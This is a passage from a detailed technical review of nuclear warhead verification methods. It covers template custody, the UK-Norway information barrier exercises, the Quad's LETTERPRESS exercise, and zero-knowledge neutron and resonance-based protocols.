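A match shows only that two items have the same design. Kiernan and colleagues state that the method cannot show whether two measurements came from the same object, so a host could present one warhead twice unless inspectors tagged it. Dismantling a warhead also changes its signature by removing materials that stood between the fissile parts and the detector. Inspectors who want to follow dismantlement therefore need separate templates for the warhead and for each component they check.

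### Who keeps the template

A template has to last as long as the inspections do. Kiernan and colleagues warn that keeping such records, possibly for the whole dismantlement programme, increases the risk of accidental release. The inspector worries instead that the host might replace the template with one that matches a hoax item.

Under the proposal, the parties would keep the templates on removable disks in a tamper-proof facility with a dual lock, which neither side could open alone. They would store the measuring equipment the same way. Inspectors under two earlier missile treaties, INF and START, had used dual locks for radiation detectors. Templates, unlike detectors, hold weapon data between visits, so a failed lock could expose a design. Either party could also halt inspections by refusing to come and open the lock.

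TRIS adds a digital signature. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the red side combines the two into a private key that neither party can work out from its own number. The machine signs the template with this key and writes the signed template to a memory chip that accepts data only once. The key disappears when the power goes off. At later inspections, the machine uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the template. The signature does not hide the numbers in the template, so the host still has to guard the chip.

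Glaser and colleagues propose a punched card instead. The host records the template as holes in the card, along with random padding, and the machine displays a hash, a long code calculated from all the holes. The inspector keeps the hash and checks at each visit that the card still produces it. The padding prevents the inspector from recovering the template by trying likely values. If the host later agrees to reveal part of the template, it can cover the card with a mask that exposes only the holes for that part. A fully electronic record signed as a whole does not allow this kind of partial disclosure.

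### The initialisation problem

Even perfect custody of a template is useless if the host supplied a hoax item as the reference, because the machine will then pass every good copy of the hoax and reject genuine warheads. Yan and Glaser call this initialisation problem the most fundamental challenge for templates. Kiernan and colleagues assumed that someone had already vetted the warheads and did not study how. Physical zero-knowledge methods, which avoid recording the secret, also need a reference item.

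*Warhead Confirmation* (MacArthur, 2014) lists four grounds for accepting that an item is a warhead: trust in the host, the item's provenance (where it has been), comparison with a template, and measured attributes. The first reference item has no template to match, so accepting it requires one or more of the other three grounds.

Most proposals rely on provenance to establish that the reference warhead is real. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a deployed missile, on the reasoning that a state would not arm its missiles with fakes. Kane and colleagues presume only that some of the devices at deployment sites would be working weapons. The method also assumes that the host cannot swap the warhead after learning the inspector's choice. It cannot supply a reference for types that exist only in storage, which matters because retired types are likely candidates for dismantlement.

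The inspector then has to keep track of the chosen warhead until the machine measures it. In the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), custody can begin when the host removes the weapon from its delivery vehicle and puts it in a container. The parties tag and seal the container and check the seals whenever it enters or leaves a facility. This method assumes that inspectors can be present from the start and that nobody can forge a tag or open a seal unnoticed. The council considered the available tags and seals extremely difficult to defeat without detection.

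Kiernan and colleagues propose comparing several items. The host assembles a group that it declares to be of one type, and the inspector selects perhaps three to five. The computer checks that their spectra are sufficiently alike and do not come from empty containers, then stores the average, which evens out small differences between items. The check assumes that the host has not filled the whole group with identical hoaxes, because their spectra would also match.

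Comparison is much more useful when combined with random selection from deployed weapons, as Yan and Glaser suggest. Suppose one in ten warheads in a large deployed force is fake, and the fakes are all identical. A single random pick would give a fake reference item ten per cent of the time. With five picks, the chance that all are fake falls to one in 100,000. The chance that all five are genuine is 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent are mixtures, which the computer should reject, though it could not show the inspector which items were fake.

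The problem arises again with components, because bare plutonium cores are not deployed on missiles. The National Research Council suggests that inspectors closely monitor the dismantling of one randomly selected weapon of each type, then use that weapon and its parts to make the templates. Inspectors could search the empty dismantling room beforehand, watch its entrance and seal the containers that came out. The host would have to accept this intrusion at least once per type, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the room had no hidden stock or entrance.

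Tewell also lists attribute measurements as a way to establish the first template. This is easier to arrange, but a hoax item that passed the attribute tests could become the standard for every later item.

### Choosing between them, or using both

Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit agreements covering many items of the same type, while attributes suit items of different types with common features. They also report that experts generally consider templates more robust against cheating. That seems right if the reference item is genuine. If it is fake, the template's precision helps the host, because the machine will confirm items that match the fake. An attribute limit is cruder, but each new item has to meet it independently of any earlier one.

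Governments have so far worked more on attribute systems than on template systems. Yan and Glaser trace the shift toward attributes in the 1990s to the planned plutonium store at Mayak and to unresolved worries about how sensitive templates were. They expect the first jointly developed systems to use attributes, since several nuclear-weapon states have already built attribute systems. They also note that, even without a reference item, a template can show that a group of items is identical or that a stored item's signature has not changed.

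Template and attribute systems can use the same detector data, and Yan and Glaser see attributes as a useful complement that adds confidence in a template match. Kane and colleagues propose an approach modelled on IAEA inspections, with quick attribute checks on some items and more precise template comparisons to resolve anomalies and deter deception. Inspectors need not compare every item with a template. The National Research Council calculated that if a tenth of the stock is fake, a random sample of 22 items has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one fake. If only one item in a hundred is fake, the same chance requires a sample of 230.

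## What did the United Kingdom and Norway learn by building a barrier together?

The American, Russian and Chinese systems all came from laboratories in states with nuclear weapons. In 2007 the United Kingdom started building a barrier together with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. The two countries wrote in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that no nuclear-weapon state had tried to collaborate with a non-nuclear one in this field before.

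The British government told the 2005 review conference that it wanted to work with other governments on verification. A technical exchange with Norway began in late 2006, with help from VERTIC, a non-governmental research organisation that stayed on as an independent observer. In early 2007, four Norwegian laboratories met the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and all agreed they could do useful unclassified work. The Norwegians wanted to learn how a state without nuclear weapons could help increase confidence in another state's disarmament.

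The partners chose to research two areas, an information barrier and managed access. Managed access means the arrangements a host makes so that visitors without security clearance can enter a secret site.

### A design without weapon data

A barrier shows only a coloured light, so the inspector has to trust everything behind it. Inspectors have more reason to trust a machine if their own engineers helped choose the parts and write the calculations than if they receive it finished. But joint design risked breaching the treaty's ban on helping other states towards a weapon. Engineers usually start from what they have to measure, but nobody could tell the Norwegian engineers what a British warhead contains or what its radiation looks like.

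The partners therefore kept all weapon data out of the project. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), their later working paper, states that they never discussed or used such information, "either explicitly or tacitly". Tacit disclosure is harder to avoid, because a British engineer could reveal something by objecting to a proposed limit that real warheads would fail.

For the early work, the team replaced plutonium with cobalt-60, a common radioactive source. The UK government explained that using a surrogate let the participants discuss all the technical problems freely. Cobalt-60 is also much easier to recognize than weapons-grade plutonium. It emits two strong gamma rays, at 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts, and the software only has to find them, without separating overlapping peaks or calculating a ratio. The cobalt prototypes could therefore show that the two countries could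 build a working barrier together, but they revealed little about how well it would measure plutonium. Rival AI companies could begin the same way, with invented incident records, but would still have to find out how their machine handled real ones.

By June 2009 the partners had built two prototypes from the same design, one in each country. Each consists of a germanium detector and a lightweight, battery-powered electronic unit. The unit records the energies of the gamma rays, and its software checks whether they match the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data.

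The engineers used standard commercial parts and divided the unit into modules so that inspectors could look for unauthorized changes. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module and then examine it thoroughly. Afterwards, they could check every module except the one that processes the data. The host has good reason to withhold that module because it has handled the secret measurement, but it is also where a dishonest host could most easily change the result.

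### Following a pretend bomb

The partners tried out the prototypes in a role-play. In the scenario, a nuclear-weapon state called Torland has ten "Odin" gravity bombs left and invites Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantling of one. Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania, reversing their real roles partly to reduce the risk of proliferation, since Norwegian hosts had no weapon secrets to give away. The reversal also let each side see the problem from the other's point of view.

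The British inspectors made a familiarisation visit to the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008, then returned in June 2009 and followed the bomb for several days. They searched the dismantling area with gamma and neutron detectors, sealed it, and then monitored everything that went in or out except the closed containers said to hold the bomb or its parts. The hosts did not let them watch the bomb being opened. At agreed stages, the hosts presented the bomb or its core in a sealed container for the barrier to check. A photograph in *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian laboratories, shows a host representative taking the measurement while an inspector looks on.

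The hosts supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, including the seals, so the inspectors needed a mark that the hosts could not copy. The inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to the seals and photographed the random pattern. Later they compared photographs using their own software, in a room with few restrictions. This comparison was very effective, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The hosts were also sometimes outnumbered, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

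The hosts also learned to be careful about answering requests one at a time, because answers that are harmless on their own can be sensitive together. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen them all.

The barrier showed a green light all four times the players used it. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the dismantling process as Torland said, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets.

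This result is weaker than it sounds because the 2009 exercise recorded the inspectors' confidence but, unlike Field Test 34, did not measure how often they were right. The partners identified several moments when Torland could have diverted material or rigged a measurement, but they describe no attempt to do either. The inspectors also did not authenticate the equipment, and the players assumed that both sides had approved it beforehand.

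The green lights also did not show whether the object was an Odin bomb, because the barrier recognized only the cobalt that stood in for its plutonium. The hosts therefore provided redacted documents about the bomb's history and let a few inspectors see its outer casing. The partners concluded that such documents have limited value unless measurements support them. They thought a state without nuclear weapons could help maintain the chain of custody, the unbroken record of where an item has been. They did not know what role such a state could play in solving the initialisation problem.

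### The visit of December 2010

The players had treated security lightly in 2009, so the partners designed their next exercise around it. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), a presentation to treaty members, describes how the British now played Torland and the Norwegians inspected. The exercise took place at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area with no connection to warhead dismantlement. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and respond to requests without volunteering help. The two sides spent the first day negotiating.

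| What the inspectors wanted | What the hosts allowed |
|---|---|
| Details of the buildings, containers and processes | Limited information |
| Access to the buildings | Managed access, with limits on time and numbers |
| Equipment on site for a trial of seals | Equipment that the hosts supplied and operated, with random selection and a check by the inspectors |
| Measurements to confirm the declaration | Measurements through an information barrier |
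| Access to the transport stages | None |

On the second day the inspectors entered the storage building in two shifts and saw the Odin container. They chose seals at random from the hosts' supply, and the hosts attached them for the inspectors to check. Random selection partly made up for having to use the hosts' equipment. But the hosts would not discuss how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals would work. The inspectors also had no plans of the building and little freedom to move around it, so they could not identify routes someone might use to remove material. The two sides also misunderstood each other about what the building was for, because of ambiguous wording.

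The missing information also undermined the barrier before anyone had used it in the building. The inspectors had to plan how to take a measurement there, but they knew too little about the building and the container to rule out "spoofing", in which the host arranges for the detector to give a false result. For example, a radioactive source hidden behind a wall could change the reading even if the machine worked as designed. The inspectors did not develop a suitable plan.

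Fire and explosives safety regulations restricted the inspectors more than they had expected, limiting how many could enter, how long they could stay and how easily they could communicate. They completed the visit but had little confidence in its results.

Tighter security explains at most part of the drop in confidence since 2009. The two countries had also swapped roles, the inspectors were on an introductory visit, and the organisers had deliberately made the hosts less helpful. But the spoofing problem exists regardless of the comparison with 2009. Even fully authenticating the barrier would not have solved it, because the inspectors' doubts were about the equipment's surroundings.

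In December 2011 the partners discussed their work with officials from the United States and from twelve states without nuclear weapons. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK*, the report on this workshop, delegates widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technological development. They found the scenario realistic but noted that a real inspection might be more hostile. They also discussed how much confidence would be enough, since complete certainty was impossible, but the report gives no figure.

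### Measuring real plutonium

Meanwhile, the engineers adapted the barrier to plutonium. The later version tests whether plutonium is present and whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed limit. The Trilateral Initiative used the inverse ratio, so its condition of less than 0.1 would become more than 10. The barrier does not test whether there is enough plutonium for a weapon.

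The team wrote two versions of the software that perform the same calculation, to see which would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a high-level programming language. A reviewer can follow the calculation fairly easily, but a separate program, the compiler, translates it into the binary code that the processor runs, so the inspector has to be sure of the compiler too. The other is in assembly code, which corresponds almost instruction by instruction to the binary code. There is less translation to check, but the program is much harder to read.

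Norway and the United Kingdom described this comparison in 2015 but did not say which version was better. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a program, can help verify this kind of software.

The first measurements of plutonium in a realistic setting took place in autumn 2012 at a licensed nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European body that oversees civil nuclear material, were present. The samples each weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of isotope ratios. The engineers then changed the analysis to calculate the ratios more accurately. In 2014 they tested the improved method on internationally recognized plutonium standards with a useful range of ratios. This was a fairer test than running the new method on the old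 data, because engineers can easily fit a method too closely to the measurements that prompted it.

The partners used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not give the rates. They considered it more important to work out what a result would mean in a real inspection, where the inspector does not know the true ratio.

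Some invented numbers show why laboratory error rates are not enough. Suppose the barrier wrongly fails five per cent of genuine items and wrongly passes one per cent of hoax items, and the inspectors think that one item in ten is a hoax. The chance that an item with a green light is a hoax is then:

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

If the host knows a way to spoof the measurement that works half the time, 0.5 replaces 0.01 and the chance rises to about 5.5 per cent, although the barrier performs as well as before on ordinary samples. The inspector could not learn which figure to use from any test on laboratory standards.

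The partners published their algorithm, and Norwegian researchers later re-examined it in *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019), using data from plutonium samples that the team had measured during development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, which could matter a great deal in a building that holds other nuclear material. They also examined how other radioactive sources might be used to spoil the result.

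In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied the algorithm to measurements of used reactor fuel, which is a hard test because the fuel contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established program for measuring isotopes, though the other substances caused some discrepancies.

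These findings show that two governments can agree on a calculation that still has weaknesses, though they do not mean that the barrier would fail in an inspection. Publication made those weaknesses easier to find, but it would also help a host who wanted to exploit them.

### Trust and confidence

After the exercises of 2008 to 2010, the partners were unsure what "high confidence" meant when the host controlled so much of what inspectors could see. To study this, they developed a series of student exercises with King's College London. The exercises began in Norway in 2013, and by April 2015 students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken part in six. According to Reistad's *Disarmament Verification* (2016), there had been eight by November 2016.

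The students first attended lectures and received a briefing on the imaginary treaty and its rules, so that confusion about the scenario would not distort the results. The researchers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust. They then used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation to see how the students' assessments changed.

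For the study, the King's College researchers defined confidence as "what you know to be true", a judgement based on evidence. They defined trust as a belief, one party's positive expectations about another's motives and intentions. A state may have little confidence that it would notice cheating by a treaty partner it trusts, or be quite sure that it would notice cheating by one it distrusts. Norway and the United Kingdom conclude that verification must produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other.

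By this standard, some of the confidence in the 2009 exercise may have been trust. The British inspectors cited Torland's "exemplary" cooperation as one reason for their conclusion, and the teams had become friendlier as the work went on. The inspectors also felt growing pressure to deliver what the two countries had agreed, because they expected the rest of the world to scrutinise their conclusions. A cooperative host may give inspectors better evidence, but it may also just make them less suspicious. The partners warn that familiarity can lead one side to mistake trust for confidence.

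In their own exercises, the United Kingdom and Norway found that inspectors became more confident when they could isolate and track the declared items and when they understood how the site operated. Ambiguous or inconsistent information from the host made inspectors less confident. The partners could not say how much each factor mattered. In 2015 the researchers were still analysing the student data.

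### The partners' own verdict

After eight years of work, Norway and the United Kingdom called their barrier "a research tool" for learning how two parties can build and maintain confidence in equipment. They warned that, for several reasons, it would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They had begun by looking for technical solutions and gradually came to think that what a solution can achieve depends on the treaty's purpose, what the host has declared and what inspectors may see.

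A green light on the ratio test, for example, gives inspectors much more of what they need to know if the treaty covers stored plutonium than if it counts warheads. The light is more informative if the inspectors have followed the container from a missile and searched the building for other plutonium. The barrier also cannot test for a minimum mass unless the host is willing to declare one.

Authentication also depends on how the barrier is stored and used. If the host stores it between visits, the inspector has to worry about tampering, whereas if both sides keep it under a joint seal, the main concern is the seal. The partners therefore argue that nobody can list the risks authentication must address until the inspection procedures are known. They still favour joint design, starting with a detailed specification of the data, analysis, hardware and software, and of how the parties will transport,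 use and store the equipment.

They suggest that a verification system can combine many elements that may each be weak alone. This is reasonable, but weak checks strengthen one another only if they are unlikely to fail together. In the 2010 exercise, the hosts supplied the seals, operated the equipment and withheld the building plans, so a dishonest host could have undermined all the checks at once.

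The project is good evidence that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them can design a barrier together without sharing weapon data. It is much weaker evidence that rivals could, because the two countries are NATO allies and neither had any reason to sabotage the barrier or to suspect the other of doing so. The partners could study what authentication would require, but they could not test a jointly designed machine under the distrust that adversaries would bring to a treaty.

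### The Quad and LETTERPRESS

By late 2016 the partners were considering a slightly larger group. They joined Sweden and the United States in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, so that two states with nuclear weapons and two without could practise inspections together. In October 2017 the four countries held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a British air base that once stored nuclear weapons. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes the exercise as the result of two years of discussions and working groups.

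The earlier exercises had concentrated on dismantling. LETTERPRESS covered the stages before it, from removing warheads from deployment to delivering them for dismantling, and the players also practised verifying warheads that would stay in service. They tested ways to track items in storage and transport, rules for access to the site, and methods for confirming that the host had declared everything there. These measures provide some of the context that the inspectors lacked in 2010. A barrier's result for one container is more useful if inspectors know where the container came from and whether the site holds others that the host has not declared.

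The planners needed objects that looked and behaved enough like treaty items to be useful but revealed nothing about real weapons. *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, a Sandia report by Smartt, says they wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded within the scenario and that nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states could both contribute. This supports the case for multinational inspection teams, though success in a role-play among four friendly governments does not show that such a team would catch a state determined to cheat.

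LETTERPRESS was meant to be one of many exercises, according to ExchangeMonitor's trade-press report *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). In 2022 the Quad demonstrated data authentication. In November 2026 the British and Norwegian governments announced closer cooperation on AI, including its security, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But development of their barrier seems to have stopped, and the 2021 study of reactor fuel appears to be the latest published technical work on it.

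## Can a warhead be checked without recording the secret at all?

Attribute and template systems, including the British-Norwegian barrier, record the secret and then try to keep it inside the machine. Since 2012, several groups of physicists have looked for ways to measure a warhead without the detectors ever holding the secret in readable form. If this works, the inspector can examine the equipment freely afterward, because it contains nothing the host needs to protect.

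*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, borrows an idea from cryptography. In a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper illustrates this with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that Alice was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both to see whether the totals match.

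If each bag holds 30 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 4,712, Bob counts 4,742 in each. He learns that the bags match, but not how many marbles each one holds. If one bag held only 25, Alice could hide the difference by putting five extra marbles in one bucket of a pair, but this would work only if Bob left that pair unopened, which has a one in ten chance.

A proof of this kind has to meet three conditions. Completeness means an honest host's genuine item almost always passes. Soundness means a hoax item almost always fails, whatever the host tries. Secrecy, which cryptographers call zero knowledge, means an honest host's item gives the inspector only a result they could have predicted.

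*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, defines secrecy more exactly. Let X be the secret, such as the radius of a plutonium sphere, and Y what the inspector observes. Secrecy is perfect if Y has the same probability distribution for every X that fits the host's claim. By this definition, an ordinary information barrier with a single light is also a zero-knowledge proof, as long as both sides can trust the machine. The physical methods are meant to achieve perfect secrecy without that trust. They protect only a host who follows the rules, because a hoax item produces readings the inspector could not have predicted, and those readings may reveal something about the design.

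### Topping up each detector to a known total

*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes how to check a warhead with neutrons without recording the secret. *Nature* published the protocol in 2014. The host places the item between a neutron source and an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the inside, much like an X-ray, and that image is secret.

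The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid above its boiling point. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet turns into a bubble large enough to see, and the bubble stays. A tube therefore keeps a running total over several exposures, without any electronics. This lets the host expose each tube in private beforehand and give it the complement of the count it should receive from a genuine warhead:

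preload + expected count = agreed total

The agreed total is the count a tube would reach with nothing in the beam, so both sides know it in advance. Suppose it is 5,000, and a tube behind one part of a genuine warhead should gain 3,200 bubbles. The host preloads that tube with 1,800. Neutrons arrive at random, and the standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average, so the tube ends at 5,000, give or take 71. A tube behind a thicker part might start at 4,000 and gain only 1,000, but it also ends at 5,000, give or take 71, so the inspector sees the same result in every tube.

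If a hoax item lets through only enough neutrons for 2,900 bubbles at the first position, the tube ends at about 4,700. That is 300 short, or more than four standard deviations. A reading from a genuine warhead would fall that far short by chance about once in 90,000 times.

The preload must also vary at random. If the host put exactly 1,800 bubbles in the tube every time, only the 3,200 from the measurement would vary, and the totals would spread by √3,200, or about 57, instead of 71. An inspector with enough totals could square that spread and recover 3,200, the number the host wants to hide. If the preload varies in the same way around 1,800, the two variances add up to 5,000 however the total is divided between preload and measurement. Preloading the tubes with neutrons produces this variation automatically.

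The protocol also needs enough tubes to detect smaller differences. In a simulation with an agreed total of 1,000, Glaser and colleagues tested an object whose tungsten rings the host had replaced with lead. They set the limit so that five per cent of valid items would fail and need a retest. With that limit and 60 to 65 tubes, the best test missed the swap less than one per cent of the time.

### Why the inspector chooses last

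A host could defeat this test by preloading the tubes to suit the hoax item. If the hoax gives 2,900, a preload of 2,100 would bring the total to 5,000. The protocol therefore requires the host to offer two preloaded sets, and the inspector chooses at the last moment which set goes behind the reference item and which behind the item under test.

The hoax item fails if both sets suit a genuine warhead, and the reference item fails if both suit the hoax. The host's best chance is to prepare one of each and hope that the inspector pairs each set with the item it suits, which happens half the time. The chance of this happening in all five of five rounds is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent, slightly below the exact 96.9. This is the chance of catching a host who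 cheats in this way, not the chance that the item is genuine.

Comparing many items at once is faster than repeating rounds. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 items and one reference, for which the host prepares 26 preloaded sets. If one item is a hoax, it has only a one in 26 chance of receiving the set made for it, so the inspector catches the host 96 per cent of the time. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives the same odds if every item except the reference is a hoax, because the host then needs only the one honest set to reach the reference. Any number of hoaxes in between is riskier for the host. With five hoaxes among ten items, only one of the 252 ways of dividing the sets would escape detection.

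Real measurements also miss some mismatches. For ten items, including the reference, and a one-in-ten chance of missing a mismatch, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheating host has a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). They think this may be low enough to deter cheating, and repeating the test would lower it further.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They represented the warhead with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood, and placed seven preloaded tubes behind it. They measured each arrangement ten times and added up the results, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per tube. They then rearranged the cubes to make four hoax items. The table gives the combined deviation of the seven tubes, which should be about 7 for an identical item.

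| Item under the hood | Combined deviation | Chance that an identical item would deviate this much |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The experiment shows that preloading works on real objects and can detect large changes. But the aluminium swap would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only results with less than a one per cent probability of arising by chance. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

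Secrecy was also imperfect. In the ideal protocol, the variance of the totals equals the agreed total, which was 1,191 here. The expected variance in the experiment was 2,964, because errors in calibrating the tubes and in measuring the reference pattern added to it. The reference-pattern error depends on the secret. The inspector can reduce the calibration error, and the host can reduce the reference-pattern error, by taking more measurements. The tubes had no electronics, but a camera and software counted the bubbles, and people checked the counts on large prints.

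The team used no nuclear material and tested one orientation at one neutron energy. In a full inspection, the inspector would choose the orientation, to rule out a hoax built to look right from only one side. American national laboratories have kept working on imaging with an outside beam. Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties*, expect that future treaties may require inspectors to determine a warhead's type, which would take more invasive measurements than past treaties required.

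### Masking the signal with a foil

Fast neutrons are good for measuring how much material is in their path but poor for identifying which isotope it is. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) point out in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that a well-chosen substitute could therefore pass inspection. Their method, which they tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses gamma rays and a masking foil.

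The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few exact energies and then emit them again, an effect known as nuclear resonance fluorescence. When a beam with a broad range of energies passes through a warhead, each isotope inside removes some of the rays at its own energies. The remaining rays strike a foil that the host has made from the same isotopes in secret amounts. The foil absorbs and re-emits some of them, and germanium detectors, shielded from the warhead itself, record the result. In simplified form, the height of a peak is:

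height = k × e^(−μD) × F(X)

D is the thickness of the isotope in the item, X is its thickness in the foil, μ measures how strongly the isotope absorbs at that energy, and k depends on the equipment. F(X) is the foil's contribution. If the parties use the same foil for the reference item and the item under test, F(X) does not change, so the peaks match only if D matches. An inspector who does not know X cannot work out D from the height of one peak.

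Vavrek and colleagues built the reference item from depleted uranium plates about three millimetres thick, placed between layers of plastic that stood in for explosive. For the hoax items they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area, which an ordinary radiograph would probably not have distinguished. Hoaxes made entirely with lead differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half the uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine item differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed slightly overnight. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the method classified every item correctly, taking about an hour for each.

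Real warheads are much thicker than the plates, and uranium-235 and plutonium-239 produce weaker peaks than the plates' uranium-238, so the same apparatus would need several orders of magnitude more time. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about five million dollars could test one orientation of a uranium warhead in 15 to 20 minutes, or one orientation of the most difficult plutonium design in about five hours.

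They do not claim the method is zero-knowledge, since the inspector sees the masked spectrum. An isotope has several peaks, each with its own μ, and an inspector might combine them to solve for both D and X. To prevent this, the host can put extra plates of the same materials in the beam. The inspector could then work out only the combined thickness of warhead and plates, which is an upper limit on the warhead's own thickness. The team left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong.

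Danagoulian's group at MIT then applied the masking idea to slow neutrons, which isotopes of heavy elements also absorb at characteristic energies. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated the method in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), and Engel and Danagoulian tested it experimentally in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). In the experiment, they sent pulses of neutrons through the item and a foil to a detector 15 metres from the source, and worked out each neutron's energy from its travel time.

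The researchers used a reference cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, which stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Measurements of about five minutes clearly distinguished it from cylinders with 50 and 90 per cent tungsten. A box that matched the cylinder's thickness of each metal along the beam passed when it faced the beam directly, but failed when turned by 45 and 90 degrees. An identical cylinder passed at all three angles. The researchers used a different foil for each angle, because an inspector who saw several views through the same foil could compare them and learn about the shape.

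Turning the item does not expose every false shape. Engel and Danagoulian point out that hollow spheres with walls of the same thickness but different radii would give identical results, unless the inspector also moves the beam off centre. Also, only about one in a thousand of the slow neutrons would get through 6.5 centimetres of explosive. The method therefore suits a bare plutonium core, so inspectors would have to follow the dismantling before they could use it.

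Engel and Danagoulian also do not claim full zero-knowledge. In their simulations, when the foil contained 1.8 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector could not tell whether the core's mass was zero or more than enough for a chain reaction. Kowitt and colleagues have since added an analog barrier that passes on only the counts in chosen energy windows.

A foil matched to a hoax item would work like a dishonest preload, so the inspector has to be sure that nobody changes the foil between the two measurements. Vavrek and colleagues suggest joint custody. Engel and Danagoulian leave the foil in place while they swap the items. They also want the parties to agree on a minimum count rate so that the host cannot make the foil too thick to measure through.

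### Objections from Sandia

In September 2014 a group at Sandia, including specialists in cryptography, arms control and radiation detection, spent a day examining the bubble-detector protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes the group's conclusions. The group thought highly of the inspector's last-minute choice, which works with any type of detector and reduces how much the inspector has to know about the equipment, but had more doubts about secrecy.

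Any result that is not flat reveals part of the preload. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the tube in the earlier example would still hold 1,800 bubbles, and the inspector could subtract them from 5,000 to get the secret 3,200. Philippe and colleagues think the risk of a leak might deter cheating. That is reasonable for a host who presents a hoax item, but an honest host whose equipment breaks down could also reveal the secret.

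Small errors could also reveal information over repeated measurements. If the warhead is slightly out of place, the edges of its parts no longer line up with the preloads, and some tubes read high and others low. Suppose one tube reads ten bubbles too high every time. In a single measurement, the noise of 71 bubbles would hide this error. Averaging 900 measurements reduces the noise to about 2.4 bubbles, which makes the error obvious. An inspector who kept the results could slowly assemble a faint outline of the design.

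Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already suggested part of a remedy in 2013. The host can shuffle the tubes before the inspector counts them, because the test depends on how widely the totals spread, not on where each tube stood. The Sandia group also proposed shuffling but warned that nobody had established whether an unusual spread could itself reveal something secret.

In 2015 Glaser and Goldston proposed a further safeguard against accidents. Without looking at the tubes, the parties photograph them on film and leave the film undeveloped. The host checks the tubes in private and releases them only if they are flat. The inspector then counts them and compares them with the photographs to make sure the host has not changed anything. Alternatively, the host checks only some of the tubes before releasing the rest.

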